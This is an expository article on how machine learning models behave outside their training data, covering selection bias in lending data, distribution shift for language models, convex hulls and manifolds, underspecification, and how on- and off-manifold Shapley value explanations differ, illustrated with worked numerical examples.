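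A more efficient solution is to look for such cases deliberately. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, distinguishes several meanings of "representative sample". In one, the sample's frequencies match the population's. In another, the sample covers every relevant subgroup well enough, even if some are overrepresented. With 500 extra cases from the rare region, the standard error of the accuracy estimate there would be about one percentage point at 95% accuracy. These cases should be weighted so that the region still counts for only 0.001 of the overall average.

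A sample of any size will contain no test cases from a region with probability zero. If the region is realistic and this population happens to leave it out, someone can collect data from another population, but if the region is off the manifold, there are no data to collect.

### When the sample comes from the wrong population

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The labelled data therefore come from accepted applicants, but the model has to assess everyone who applies. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared for trial.

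Selection can distort the data by changing how common each kind of applicant is or how features relate to outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second, in which staff reject applicants with a court judgment against them even if the scoring model approves them. If court judgments are not among the features, accepted applicants will be safer than rejected ones with the same x.

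The first distortion is easier to correct. If half of all applicants are self-employed but only a fifth of accepted ones are, the analyst can count each accepted self-employed person 2.5 times. In general, the weight is the probability of x among all applicants divided by its probability among accepted ones. This fails where no accepted applicant has that x, because the denominator is zero. As Kozodoi and colleagues observe, a reweighted training set still consists of accepted clients, so it doesn't cover regions that contain only rejects.

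Tests on accepted applicants are also misleading, and usually make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, which gave them a sample of the whole population of applicants to check against. They estimate that the lender could raise its profit by about 8% if it chose its acceptance rate using an evaluation method that also accounts for rejected applicants.

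Höltgen and Williamson present an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that gives the exact size of the bias. For a population of N cases, of which m are in the sample,

error rate in the sample − error rate in the population = ρ · √((N − m)/m) · σ.

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and being a case the model gets wrong, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose 400,000 people apply, the bank accepts 50,000, and the model is wrong about 5% of all applicants, so that σ is 0.218. If ρ is only −0.05, the error rate among accepted applicants is 2.1%. The usual formula would give this rate a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points, but the rate is off by 2.9 points. A random sample of 57 applicants would typically come as close to the true rate. Doubling both the applicants and the acceptances would not reduce the gap,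 because (N − m)/m would stay the same.

Labelled data can leave out much of a real population. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications that the American lending company LendingClub received in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with a known outcome. The company required a credit score of at least 660, so the 180,903 applicants with lower scores, nearly half of the total, got no loans. Their applications are real, so they are on the manifold of inputs, but their probability in the labelled population is zero.

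Mansouri compared three models by their average loss on the worst 5% of cases. Among borrowers, a logistic regression that gives extra weight to defaults did best, with a loss of 0.661, against 0.795 for a model made of decision trees and 0.801 for an ordinary logistic regression. Among all applicants, the weighted regression did worst, with a loss of 0.813, against 0.733 for the decision trees and 0.805 for the ordinary regression. But the figures for all applicants are extrapolations, because they assume that rejected applicants would default as often as a model fitted to borrowers predicts. If the true odds of default could be anywhere from half to twice the predicted odds, the decision trees would still have a lower loss than both regressions, but it would be unclear which regression did better.

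A sample can also come from the wrong population without any selection, because conditions differ between when and where the data were collected and when and where the model is used. This is called distribution shift. It may affect only the inputs, as when a bank opens a branch in a town with more pensioners, or it may affect the labels that go with them, as when a recession makes the same applicants default more often. *Predictive Representativity* points out that even a perfect sample of one population is no evidence about performance in another. To apply a test result to another population, we need an assumption about what the two populations have in common.

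### Three populations for a language model

A language model's data come from at least three populations. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in documents such as web pages, books and computer code, so x is the text so far and y is the next token. In fine-tuning, its developer trains it on prompts paired with good responses, which people or other models write. After release, its inputs are whatever users send. A request to make an email sound friendlier is common among users' prompts and rare on web pages. Benchmarks add a fourth population. Miller treats their questions as draws from a large imaginary stock of similar questions, so a benchmark score estimates performance on that stock, which may not resemble what users ask.

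In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied the gap between fine-tuning data and users' prompts. They kept the pretraining fixed by fine-tuning three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on different parts of WildChat, a collection of a million queries gathered from people in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They divided the English prompts by month, by type of user (how early someone joined and how much they wrote) and by region, then made 192 pairings, each with one population for fine-tuning and a different one for the prompts to answer. For each pairing, GPT-4o judged whether the model's response was better than that of a second model fine-tuned on the population the prompts came from.

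The models with mismatched data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between types of user. A model can lose a comparison by a small margin, so these percentages don't measure how much accuracy fell. Time had a milder effect in Seegmiller and Preum's example, where a model fine-tuned on the first few months of prompts lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from several months later and tied 15%. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones with broader fine-tuning data.

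Every prompt in WildChat is realistic, because someone wrote it. If a model is fine-tuned only on prompts from California, a prompt from Tokyo can be very improbable in its fine-tuning population but still be on the manifold of users' prompts. A training population can also include unrealistic inputs. Some developers black out random squares in their training photographs, creating pictures no camera would have produced, so that a classifier learns not to rely on any single part of the picture.

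### Outside the hull, outside the population, off the manifold

People often say that a model is extrapolating when its input is unlike the training data, but "unlike" can mean several things. One common definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By this definition, a model interpolates when its input is inside the hull and extrapolates when its input is outside.

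Suppose a weather station records each wind direction as a point on a circle of radius 1. The convex hull of its readings is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so any direction not yet recorded lies outside the hull, however many readings there are. That direction is still on the manifold, which is the circle, and it may come from the same population as the others. The average of a recorded south wind and a recorded west wind is in the hull but off the circle, so it is not a wind direction.

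High-dimensional data generally behave like the wind readings. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, or about 10¹³ for d = 100. This happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary, a reason also given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius.

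A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent this. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. They also tested real images, using a trained network's 512-dimensional internal representation. In ten randomly chosen dimensions, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. In thirty dimensions, 14% of the handwritten digits and practically none of the photographs were inside.

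Test images that fall outside the convex hull of the training images still come from the same population, and image classifiers do well on them. So being outside the hull is not in itself a reason to distrust a model, and a test score already reflects performance on such points. Engineers who use a learned model to search for good designs sometimes restrict the search to the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says this may be too conservative for the same reason. The hull can also be too permissive, because some averages of training points lie off the manifold.

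| Input | In the hull? | In the training population? | On the manifold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wind direction, same season as the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| North wind in winter, when the training data have only south and west winds from summer | No | No | Yes |
| Applicant aged 40, when age is the only feature and all borrowers were under 25 or over 65 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average of a south wind and a west wind | Yes | No | No |
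| Applicant with −2 pets | No | No | No |

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) divides the points outside the convex hull into two groups, using the affine hull, which is the flat space that the training points span, such as an infinite line or plane. He calls prediction extrapolation if the point is outside the convex hull but in the affine hull, and hyperpolation if it is outside both. The bank's records of yearly and monthly salary lie on a line, so a salary between two known ones calls for interpolation, and one higher than any so far calls for extrapolation. A yearly salary of 48,000 euros with a monthly salary of 1,000 is off the line, so it calls for hyperpolation.

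When the manifold is curved, this definition misses many off-manifold points. The world's mobile phones lie close to the Earth's surface, but the smallest flat space that contains them is all of three-dimensional space, so a phone at the Earth's centre would count as interpolation. Ord suggests a version for this case in which interpolation and extrapolation follow the surface and hyperpolation leaves it at a right angle, away from or towards the Earth's centre.

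Ord argues that we can sometimes make a good guess away from the data. Suppose we know a function only along a line, where it equals cos(√(x² + 400)). This is a slice, at y = 20, through the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)), whose formula is simpler because it doesn't contain the 400. Someone who expects simple laws might guess the ripple and predict the function's values across the whole plane. But a corrugated sheet that repeats the same curve at every y fits the data equally well, as do infinitely many other surfaces.

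## Why training does not settle what a model does off the manifold

A trained model f is like a function known only along a line. Training and testing use the values of f only at points on the manifold, and many functions share those values but differ elsewhere.

### Functions that are zero on the manifold

Let f be a model and h any function that is zero on the manifold, whatever its values elsewhere. Then f + h has the same output as f on every training and test example, so it has the same loss and the same test score, however much data we collect. Suppose a factory predicts the weight of its tiles from length, width and area, and every tile weighs 1 gram per unit of area. The model f(x) = x₃ predicts every tile's weight exactly. Since Ψ(x) = x₃ − x₁x₂ is zero for every real rectangle, f − Ψ, or x₁x₂, is also exact on every tile, and so is f + 5Ψ. At the splice (2, 3, 20), these three models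 predict 20, 6 and 90 grams.

Frye and colleagues count such alternatives by adding multiples of the n − d constraints to the n inputs of f before computing its output. There are n(n − d) multiples to choose, and every choice gives a model that behaves identically on the data. For the rectangles that makes a three-dimensional class of equivalent models, and for 784-pixel digits with d = 152 the class has about half a million dimensions. (If f does not use all its inputs, some of these models coincide.)

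The class of all functions that agree with f on the manifold is larger still, because we can multiply a constraint by any function before adding it:

f(x) + Σ aₖ(x)Ψₖ(x), with the sum over k = 1, …, n − d.

Here each aₖ is an arbitrary function. For the tiles, we could add x₁Ψ, x₁²Ψ, x₁³Ψ and so on. None of these is a linear combination of the others, so the class has infinitely many dimensions.

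In practice, training searches a particular family of functions, which may contain few members of this class. If the factory allows only linear models of its tiles, a model's values on the curved surface determine its values everywhere, because the only linear function that is zero on the whole surface is zero everywhere. But the model's predictions for splices then follow from the decision to use a linear model, and the tiles provide no evidence for that decision. Large neural networks can approximate any continuous function, so using such a network rules out very few functions.

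Smoothness also limits how much models can differ near the manifold. If two models agree on the manifold and neither changes by more than K per unit of distance, they differ by at most 2Kr at a distance r from the manifold.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a dataset has two features that are always equal, x₁ = x₂ = t, perhaps because someone stored the same thermometer reading twice. The target is 2t, and the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The manifold is the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. The model's output on this line is (w₁ + w₂)t, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−10, 12).

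Which of these pairs training finds depends on where it starts. The average squared error is

L(w) = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² · E[t²].

The derivatives of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) · E[t²]. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a little way against these derivatives, so both weights change by the same amount. The weights therefore move only along the direction (1, 1), and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

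Training that starts with weights (0.9, −0.3), which sum to 0.6, adds 0.7 to each weight and ends at model A = (1.6, 0.4). Training that starts with (−0.5, 0.5) adds 1 to each and ends at model B = (0.5, 1.5).

| Input | On the manifold? | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| (5, −5) | No | 6 | −5 |

At the point (t + s, t − s), which is off the manifold unless s = 0, the output is 2t + (w₁ − w₂)s. For each unit increase in s, A's output rises by 1.2 and B's falls by 1. An explanation method that changes one feature at a time will therefore describe A and B differently, even though they give the same output on every real input.

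Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. With a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) and steps of size η, each step multiplies the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ = 0.001, 5,000 steps reduce A's difference from 1.2 to 0.008. If λ is small, A and B both end up with weights near (1, 1) and output about 1 for the input (1, 0). They agree only because of the penalty, since the weights (2, 0) fit the data just as well as (1, 1).

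Measurement noise makes x₁ and x₂ differ slightly and so gives training some information about w₁ − w₂, but He, Tsai and Ward (2022) show in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* that estimating this difference accurately can take a lot of data. They study linear regression on data that lie on a flat subspace, apart from noise of standard deviation σ in the normal directions. If the model cannot fit the target exactly, its remaining error will correlate with the noise by chance. With N training examples, the best-fitting weight in a normal direction is then typically of the order of 1/(σ√N). For σ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples this is about 1, which is as large as the differences in A and B, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a million examples. Gradient descent also needs a time of the order of 1/σ² to find this weight, and with few examples it can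 be better to stop before then.

The number of layers also affects a model's outputs off the manifold. In the linear networks that He and colleagues also analyse, several weight matrices are multiplied together. The result is still a linear model, but gradient descent takes a different path to it. The weight in the normal direction now changes during training, and it grows if the weight along the data starts between zero and its final value. For two layers with balanced starting weights and very small steps, their equations lead from A's starting point to about (1.84, 0.16) and from B's to about (0.20, 1.80). The outputs at (1, 0) are then 1.84 and 0.20 instead of 1.6 and 0.5, while every output on the manifold is unchanged.

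### Neural networks on a flat manifold

Something similar happens in networks that are not linear. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider a network with m neurons,

f(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x), with the sum over i = 1, …, m,

trained on data from a flat d-dimensional subspace. Each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by some combination of training inputs. All of these lie in the subspace, so the change does too, and the part of wᵢ in the n − d normal directions keeps its random starting value. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every picture. If black is stored as 0, the first-layer weights attached to those pixels never change.

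These leftover weights do not affect the output on the data, but they make f steep in the normal directions. Melamed and colleagues prove that with standard starting weights, the slope of f in those directions is very likely to be at least √(k(n − d)/(2mn)) at any data point, where k is the number of neurons active there. If digits lay on a flat 152-dimensional subspace and half the neurons were active, this bound would be 0.45. A picture whose pixel values are around 1 has a length of about 28, and outputs at the training points nearest the decision boundary stay small, so a step off the manifold that is short compared with that length could change the predicted class. They prove that such a step exists if n − d is large enough compared with the number of neurons. The same direction, or its opposite, works for every data point.

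The slope is also at most β√(2k(n − d)/m), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights, so smaller starting weights make f flatter off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by larger factors, changing a prediction took larger steps off the subspace, but the step needed along the subspace hardly changed.

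He and colleagues show that training also leaves the first-layer weights in normal directions unchanged in deeper networks of this kind. They illustrate this with a digit classifier that classifies 98.14% of test pictures correctly. They changed its first-layer weights along the direction in which MNIST pictures vary least. However large the change, the output for a picture of a 2 stayed the same until they also moved the picture in that direction.

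The proofs are for flat manifolds, where the normal directions are the same at every point. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one data point can be tangent at another, so training may change the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave this case open.

Starting weights may also matter less after very long training. In classification, training can always reduce the usual loss further by making the outputs larger, so the weights along the data keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same. If we trained a classifier on the equal-features data, w₁ + w₂ would grow without limit, and a difference of 1.2 would eventually be negligible beside it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) make this objection to Melamed and colleagues in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, but grant that real training stops long before the limit.

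Haldar and colleagues identify a different cause, which remains even in the limit. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small random offset in the normal directions. The offsets help tell the classes apart, so training does adjust the normal weights, whatever their starting values. For two-layer networks, they prove that the fully trained network is accurate on new data, but that the off-manifold change needed to alter its prediction shrinks as n − d grows. Measured by the largest change in any single feature, it tends to zero. Storing the same pictures at a higher resolution, with no extra detail, would therefore make a classifier more fragile off the manifold.

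### Equally accurate models that disagree

The equal-features example has a close counterpart in genetics. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so two columns of a genetic dataset can be nearly equal, and a model can use either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from every group of correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British test cases. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, for whom the same variants may not be correlated. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

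D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with similar test scores. Their simplest example is a standard model of epidemics. In the early stages, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D, just as the equal-features data determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ or w₂. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.1 per day and about 15% of the population would be ill at the peak. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, the growth rate is the same, but only about 1.5% would be ill at the peak. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

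They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The researchers then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, heavily corrupted versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
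|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Two of these networks gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, did better, but its copies still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 9% of ImageNet pictures.

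Most of these tests use inputs that are outside the training population but on the manifold, so the results are only indirect evidence about splices. But they show that identically trained models can disagree even where real data exist, and off the manifold there are no real data to reduce the disagreement. Freiesleben and König treat such disagreement as a general feature of models that extrapolate, even when the models were fitted to the same data and have similarly high test scores.

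Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately look for disagreement by training several models on the same data and penalising them for having similar input gradients. An input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest, so this penalty pushes the models to rely on different features. On its own it can fail, because the gradients can differ in the many normal directions while the models make identical predictions for every natural picture. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty on the part of each gradient that points off the manifold. This second penalty typically had no effect on accuracy for data like the training data, as we would expect if a model's sensitivity to off-manifold changes is free to vary. With both penalties, they obtained models that gave the same answers to most questions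 about a set of pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures.

Their formal definition is less convincing. It considers a set of models that all fit the data but disagree with each other on nearly every input from a broader population, and measures underspecification by the share of the model family that this set makes up. With yes-or-no labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so no set of three models could meet this condition.

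### Regular behaviour far from the data

A model's outputs can follow a pattern even where the training data do not constrain them. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets and found that their predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, it is a probability of about 10% for each class.

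Kang and colleagues traced this to weaker signals in the networks' later layers. Unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits or noisy photographs, produced weaker signals because they aligned less well with the directions that the layers' weights pick out. The output then depended mostly on the constant terms that each layer adds, and those terms alone gave nearly the best constant guess.

A developer can use a network's tendency to fall back on a constant guess when an input is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice for a guess made without seeing the input, so a network that falls back on its constant guess will abstain. This worked well in their tests on unfamiliar inputs.

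These results are good evidence against the idea that networks always behave erratically away from their data. But the pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not fully explain when it holds. Models A and B are also exceptions. If t is 0 on average, the best constant guess is 0, but their outputs at (s, −s) are 1.2s and −s, which move away from 0 without limit as s grows.

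The pattern is also compatible with the disagreement D'Amour and colleagues found, since fifty networks can all become less confident about a pixelated picture and still rank different classes first. Where the pattern holds, it comes from how networks are built and trained. An explanation that averages a network's outputs over very unusual inputs may partly reflect the network's default guess.

### Inputs without a true label

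There is no true label at (1, 0) that we could use to choose between A and B, because the target is twice the common value of the two features, and at (1, 0) the features differ. The formulas x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ all give the target for every real input, but at (1, 0) they give 1, 2 and 0.

Now suppose the features come from two thermometers in the same room, and the second sometimes fails and reads 0. Then (1, 0) can occur when the temperature is 1, and its true label is 2. Because the data-generating mechanism includes this failure, (1, 0) is on the manifold and could turn up in a test set.

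Freiesleben says that inputs may lack a true label not only when they are unrealistic but also when human experts disagree about them, as with a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. He imagines an image classifier that is right about every input that has a true label. No one could fool this classifier, but it could output anything for all other inputs. Two such classifiers could therefore disagree about every input without a true label, and neither would be wrong.

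Some inputs off the manifold still have a true label. Haldar and colleagues assume that a person could label any greyscale picture. In their example, a network classifies a 5 with small changes to its background pixels as a 3. No pen and scanner would produce those changes, but anyone can see that the digit is a 5, so the network is wrong. Their assumption is reasonable for small changes to a legible digit but not for static. The tile splice (2, 3, 20) has no true weight to predict, because no such tile can exist.

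Researchers cannot measure a model's accuracy on inputs that have no true label. They can measure how much models' outputs differ on those inputs, or choose labels themselves, for example by training a digit classifier to output "not a digit" for static. The classifier's output for static can then be right or wrong, but only relative to the label they chose, and static is now part of its training population.

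## Shapley values computed on and off the manifold

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Researchers now use it to divide a model's prediction among its features, and this has become one of the most common kinds of attribution. There are two main ways to apply the rule. One runs the model on splices and gives different explanations for models A and B. The other uses only realistic inputs and gives the same explanation for both.

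### The Shapley formula

Suppose the members of a team join one at a time, and we credit each member with the increase in earnings when they join. The credit depends on the order. For example, the second of two French translators to join adds less than the first. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

For a prediction at an input x, the features are the team. A value function v(S) is the model's output when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

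φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum over all sets S that do not contain i.

The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features in S. The first is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The features' Shapley values add up to v of the full set minus v of the empty set, which is normally the model's output at x minus its average output. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two interchangeable features get equal values. The rule is linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. No other rule has all these properties. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

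### Two ways to fill in withheld features

The formula uses v(S) for every set S of features, but the model can't run unless every feature has a value. If we withhold x₂ from the model 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, we have to substitute some number for it to get an output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) divides value functions into two groups by whether they evaluate the model outside the data distribution.

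The most common off-manifold value function copies the withheld features from a random data point and averages the model's output over many such copies:

v_off(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ].

Here x_S are the known features of x, and X_R are the remaining features of a data point drawn from the whole population, whether or not it resembles x. Researchers also call this value function marginal or interventional.

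The on-manifold value function averages only over data points that have the same known features as x:

v_on(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

This is the conditional value function. If the features are independent, the known ones give no information about the others, so the two functions are equal. If they are dependent, v_off can run the model on unrealistic splices. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data that combines the known feature "never married" with the copied feature "husband". For pictures, some methods turn the withheld pixels black instead of filling them with copied values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to output "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. The explanation of a real dog picture could then depend heavily on how the classifier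 handles black pixels.

### Models A and B at the point (1, 1)

In the equal-features example, where both features equal t, model A has weights (1.6, 0.4) and model B has weights (0.5, 1.5). Suppose t averages zero over the population and we want to explain the output of 2 at the point (1, 1).

Off the manifold, if we know only x₁ = 1, we copy x₂ from a random data point. Model A's output is then 1.6 + 0.4t, which averages 1.6. On the manifold, knowing x₁ = 1 means x₂ must also be 1, so the output is 2.

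| Model and method | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, off-manifold | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 | (1.6, 0.4) |
| B, off-manifold | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| A, on-manifold | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| B, on-manifold | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |

For example, A's off-manifold value for the first feature is ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 0.4) = 1.6, and its on-manifold value for that feature is ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1. In both cases the two features' values add up to 2.

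Because Shapley values are linear in the function being explained, we can find the source of the difference by writing A as (x₁ + x₂) + 0.6(x₁ − x₂) and B as (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂). The function x₁ − x₂ is zero on every real input, so its on-manifold Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0, 0), but its off-manifold values are (1, −1). The off-manifold explanations of A and B therefore differ only because the two functions have different coefficients on x₁ − x₂, which the data do not determine.

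Every average in v_on is over real data points, so any two models that agree on the data have the same v_on and the same Shapley values. In this example, every linear model that fits the data gets (1, 1), even 2x₁, which ignores x₂. Some researchers object to giving credit to a feature that the model ignores.

Real models rarely agree exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs lead to nearly equal explanations. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that on-manifold Shapley values have this property. The squared difference between two models' Shapley values, summed over the features and averaged over the population, is at most the mean squared difference between the models' outputs.

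Off-manifold values have no such guarantee. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example, restated here with thermometers. Two thermometers measure the same temperature, which has a standard deviation of 1, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A model that outputs 10(x₁ − x₂) stays near zero on real data, with outputs typically around 0.14 in size. But its off-manifold Shapley values are 10x₁ and −10x₂, typically around 10 in size. With more accurate thermometers and a larger multiplier, the output can shrink towards zero while the Shapley values grow without limit.

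Off-manifold Shapley values can fail to show a model's dependence on a sensitive feature such as sex, because models that behave identically on the data can get different off-manifold values.

### Outliers with a known cause

The equal-features example is an extreme case. Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of Shapley value in less extreme ones.

In their first experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the correct explanation because they had designed the data. They made eight datasets, each with 10,000 points and 20 features. For 99% of the points, a hidden variable z was either 0 or 1, and every feature was z plus random noise. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features were centred on the opposite value from the rest, so an outlier might have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0.01 to 0.15 across the datasets.

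They then trained an isolation forest on each dataset, a model that splits the data at random and scores a point as an outlier if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. The forests identified the outliers with 100% accuracy in every dataset. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if the first five features did not get the five largest Shapley values. By this standard, a quarter of the off-manifold explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The on-manifold error rate was far lower at every noise level.

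The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. Take an outlier whose last fifteen features are near 1, and suppose we know ten of those fifteen. These ten are not unusual, but if we copy the other ten features from a random data point, they will be near 0 about half the time. The splice then has ten features near 0 and ten near 1, a more even split than in any real outlier. The forest may give it a high outlier score, which affects the credit of features that had nothing to do with the original anomaly. The on-manifold method fills in values near 1, because nearly all points with those ten known features have them. Frye and colleagues found that the forest's outputs for on-manifold inputs resembled its outputs for real data, while its outputs for splices followed a very different distribution.

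This experiment suits the on-manifold method particularly well. The features depend very strongly on one another, and the researchers could fill them in from the exact conditional distributions because they had written the formulas. With real data those distributions are unknown, and a poor estimate could introduce errors.

### Retraining 1,024 models

The second experiment used a real dataset that was small enough to avoid this difficulty. A random forest used people's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, such as ecstasy and mushrooms, to predict whether they had ever taken LSD. It was right for 82.2% of the test cases, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. There are only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so Frye and colleagues could fill in withheld answers by finding real people who gave the same answers to the other questions.

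To summarise a feature's importance over a whole dataset, they explained the probability that the model gives to each person's true label and averaged the Shapley values. The result is a *global Shapley value*, and they interpret it as the part of the model's accuracy that comes from that feature. (Accuracy here means the average probability that the model gives to the true label.)

They compared these values with a much more laborious calculation that involves no filling in. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features, measured each forest's accuracy, and computed how much each feature adds to accuracy on average. The results agreed with the original forest's on-manifold values but not its off-manifold values.

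This agreement is expected if the model's output is the true probability of LSD use given all ten answers. When we know only that someone has taken ecstasy, the on-manifold method averages this probability over everyone who has taken ecstasy. That average is the true probability of LSD use given ecstasy use alone, which is also what a well-trained model with only that feature would output. On-manifold values of an accurate model therefore measure how much information each feature carries about the label. They are less suitable for finding which of several correlated answers this forest relies on.

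### Negative importance

In their third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone, a kind of sea snail, as younger or older than the median age. The eight features include four weights and three lengths, which are closely correlated because they all increase with the snail's size. The network classified 78% of test cases correctly. Off the manifold, one feature had a large negative global Shapley value, which would mean that it reduced the network's accuracy. The on-manifold global values were positive.

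A medical example they suggest helps explain this. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors give intensive treatment to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Among severe cases, the risk of death is 80% with light treatment and 70% with intensive treatment. Among mild cases, it is 20% and 10%, respectively. A model outputs these risks exactly. The table shows the average probability that its filled-in output assigns to the true outcome.

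| Known features | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Treatment | 48.6% | 57.7% |
| Severity | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Both | 64.2% | 64.2% |

From these figures, the global Shapley value of treatment is −1.9 percentage points off the manifold and +3.7 on it. A patient in intensive treatment is probably severely ill, and 64% of such patients die. The off-manifold method instead fills in severity from all patients and gets a risk of 40%, which is lower than the overall average of 45%. Learning that someone is in intensive treatment therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction. (The 40% is a reasonable estimate for a different situation, in which doctors assign treatment without regard to severity.)

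In this example the off-manifold method never leaves the manifold, because mild cases in intensive treatment and severe cases in light treatment both exist. But each group makes up 5% of patients, and copying features at random would raise that to 25%. Filling in features from the marginal distribution can therefore give misleading results in two ways. It can mean running the model on impossible inputs, which is a problem with the manifold, or on realistic inputs in the wrong proportions, which is a problem with the population.

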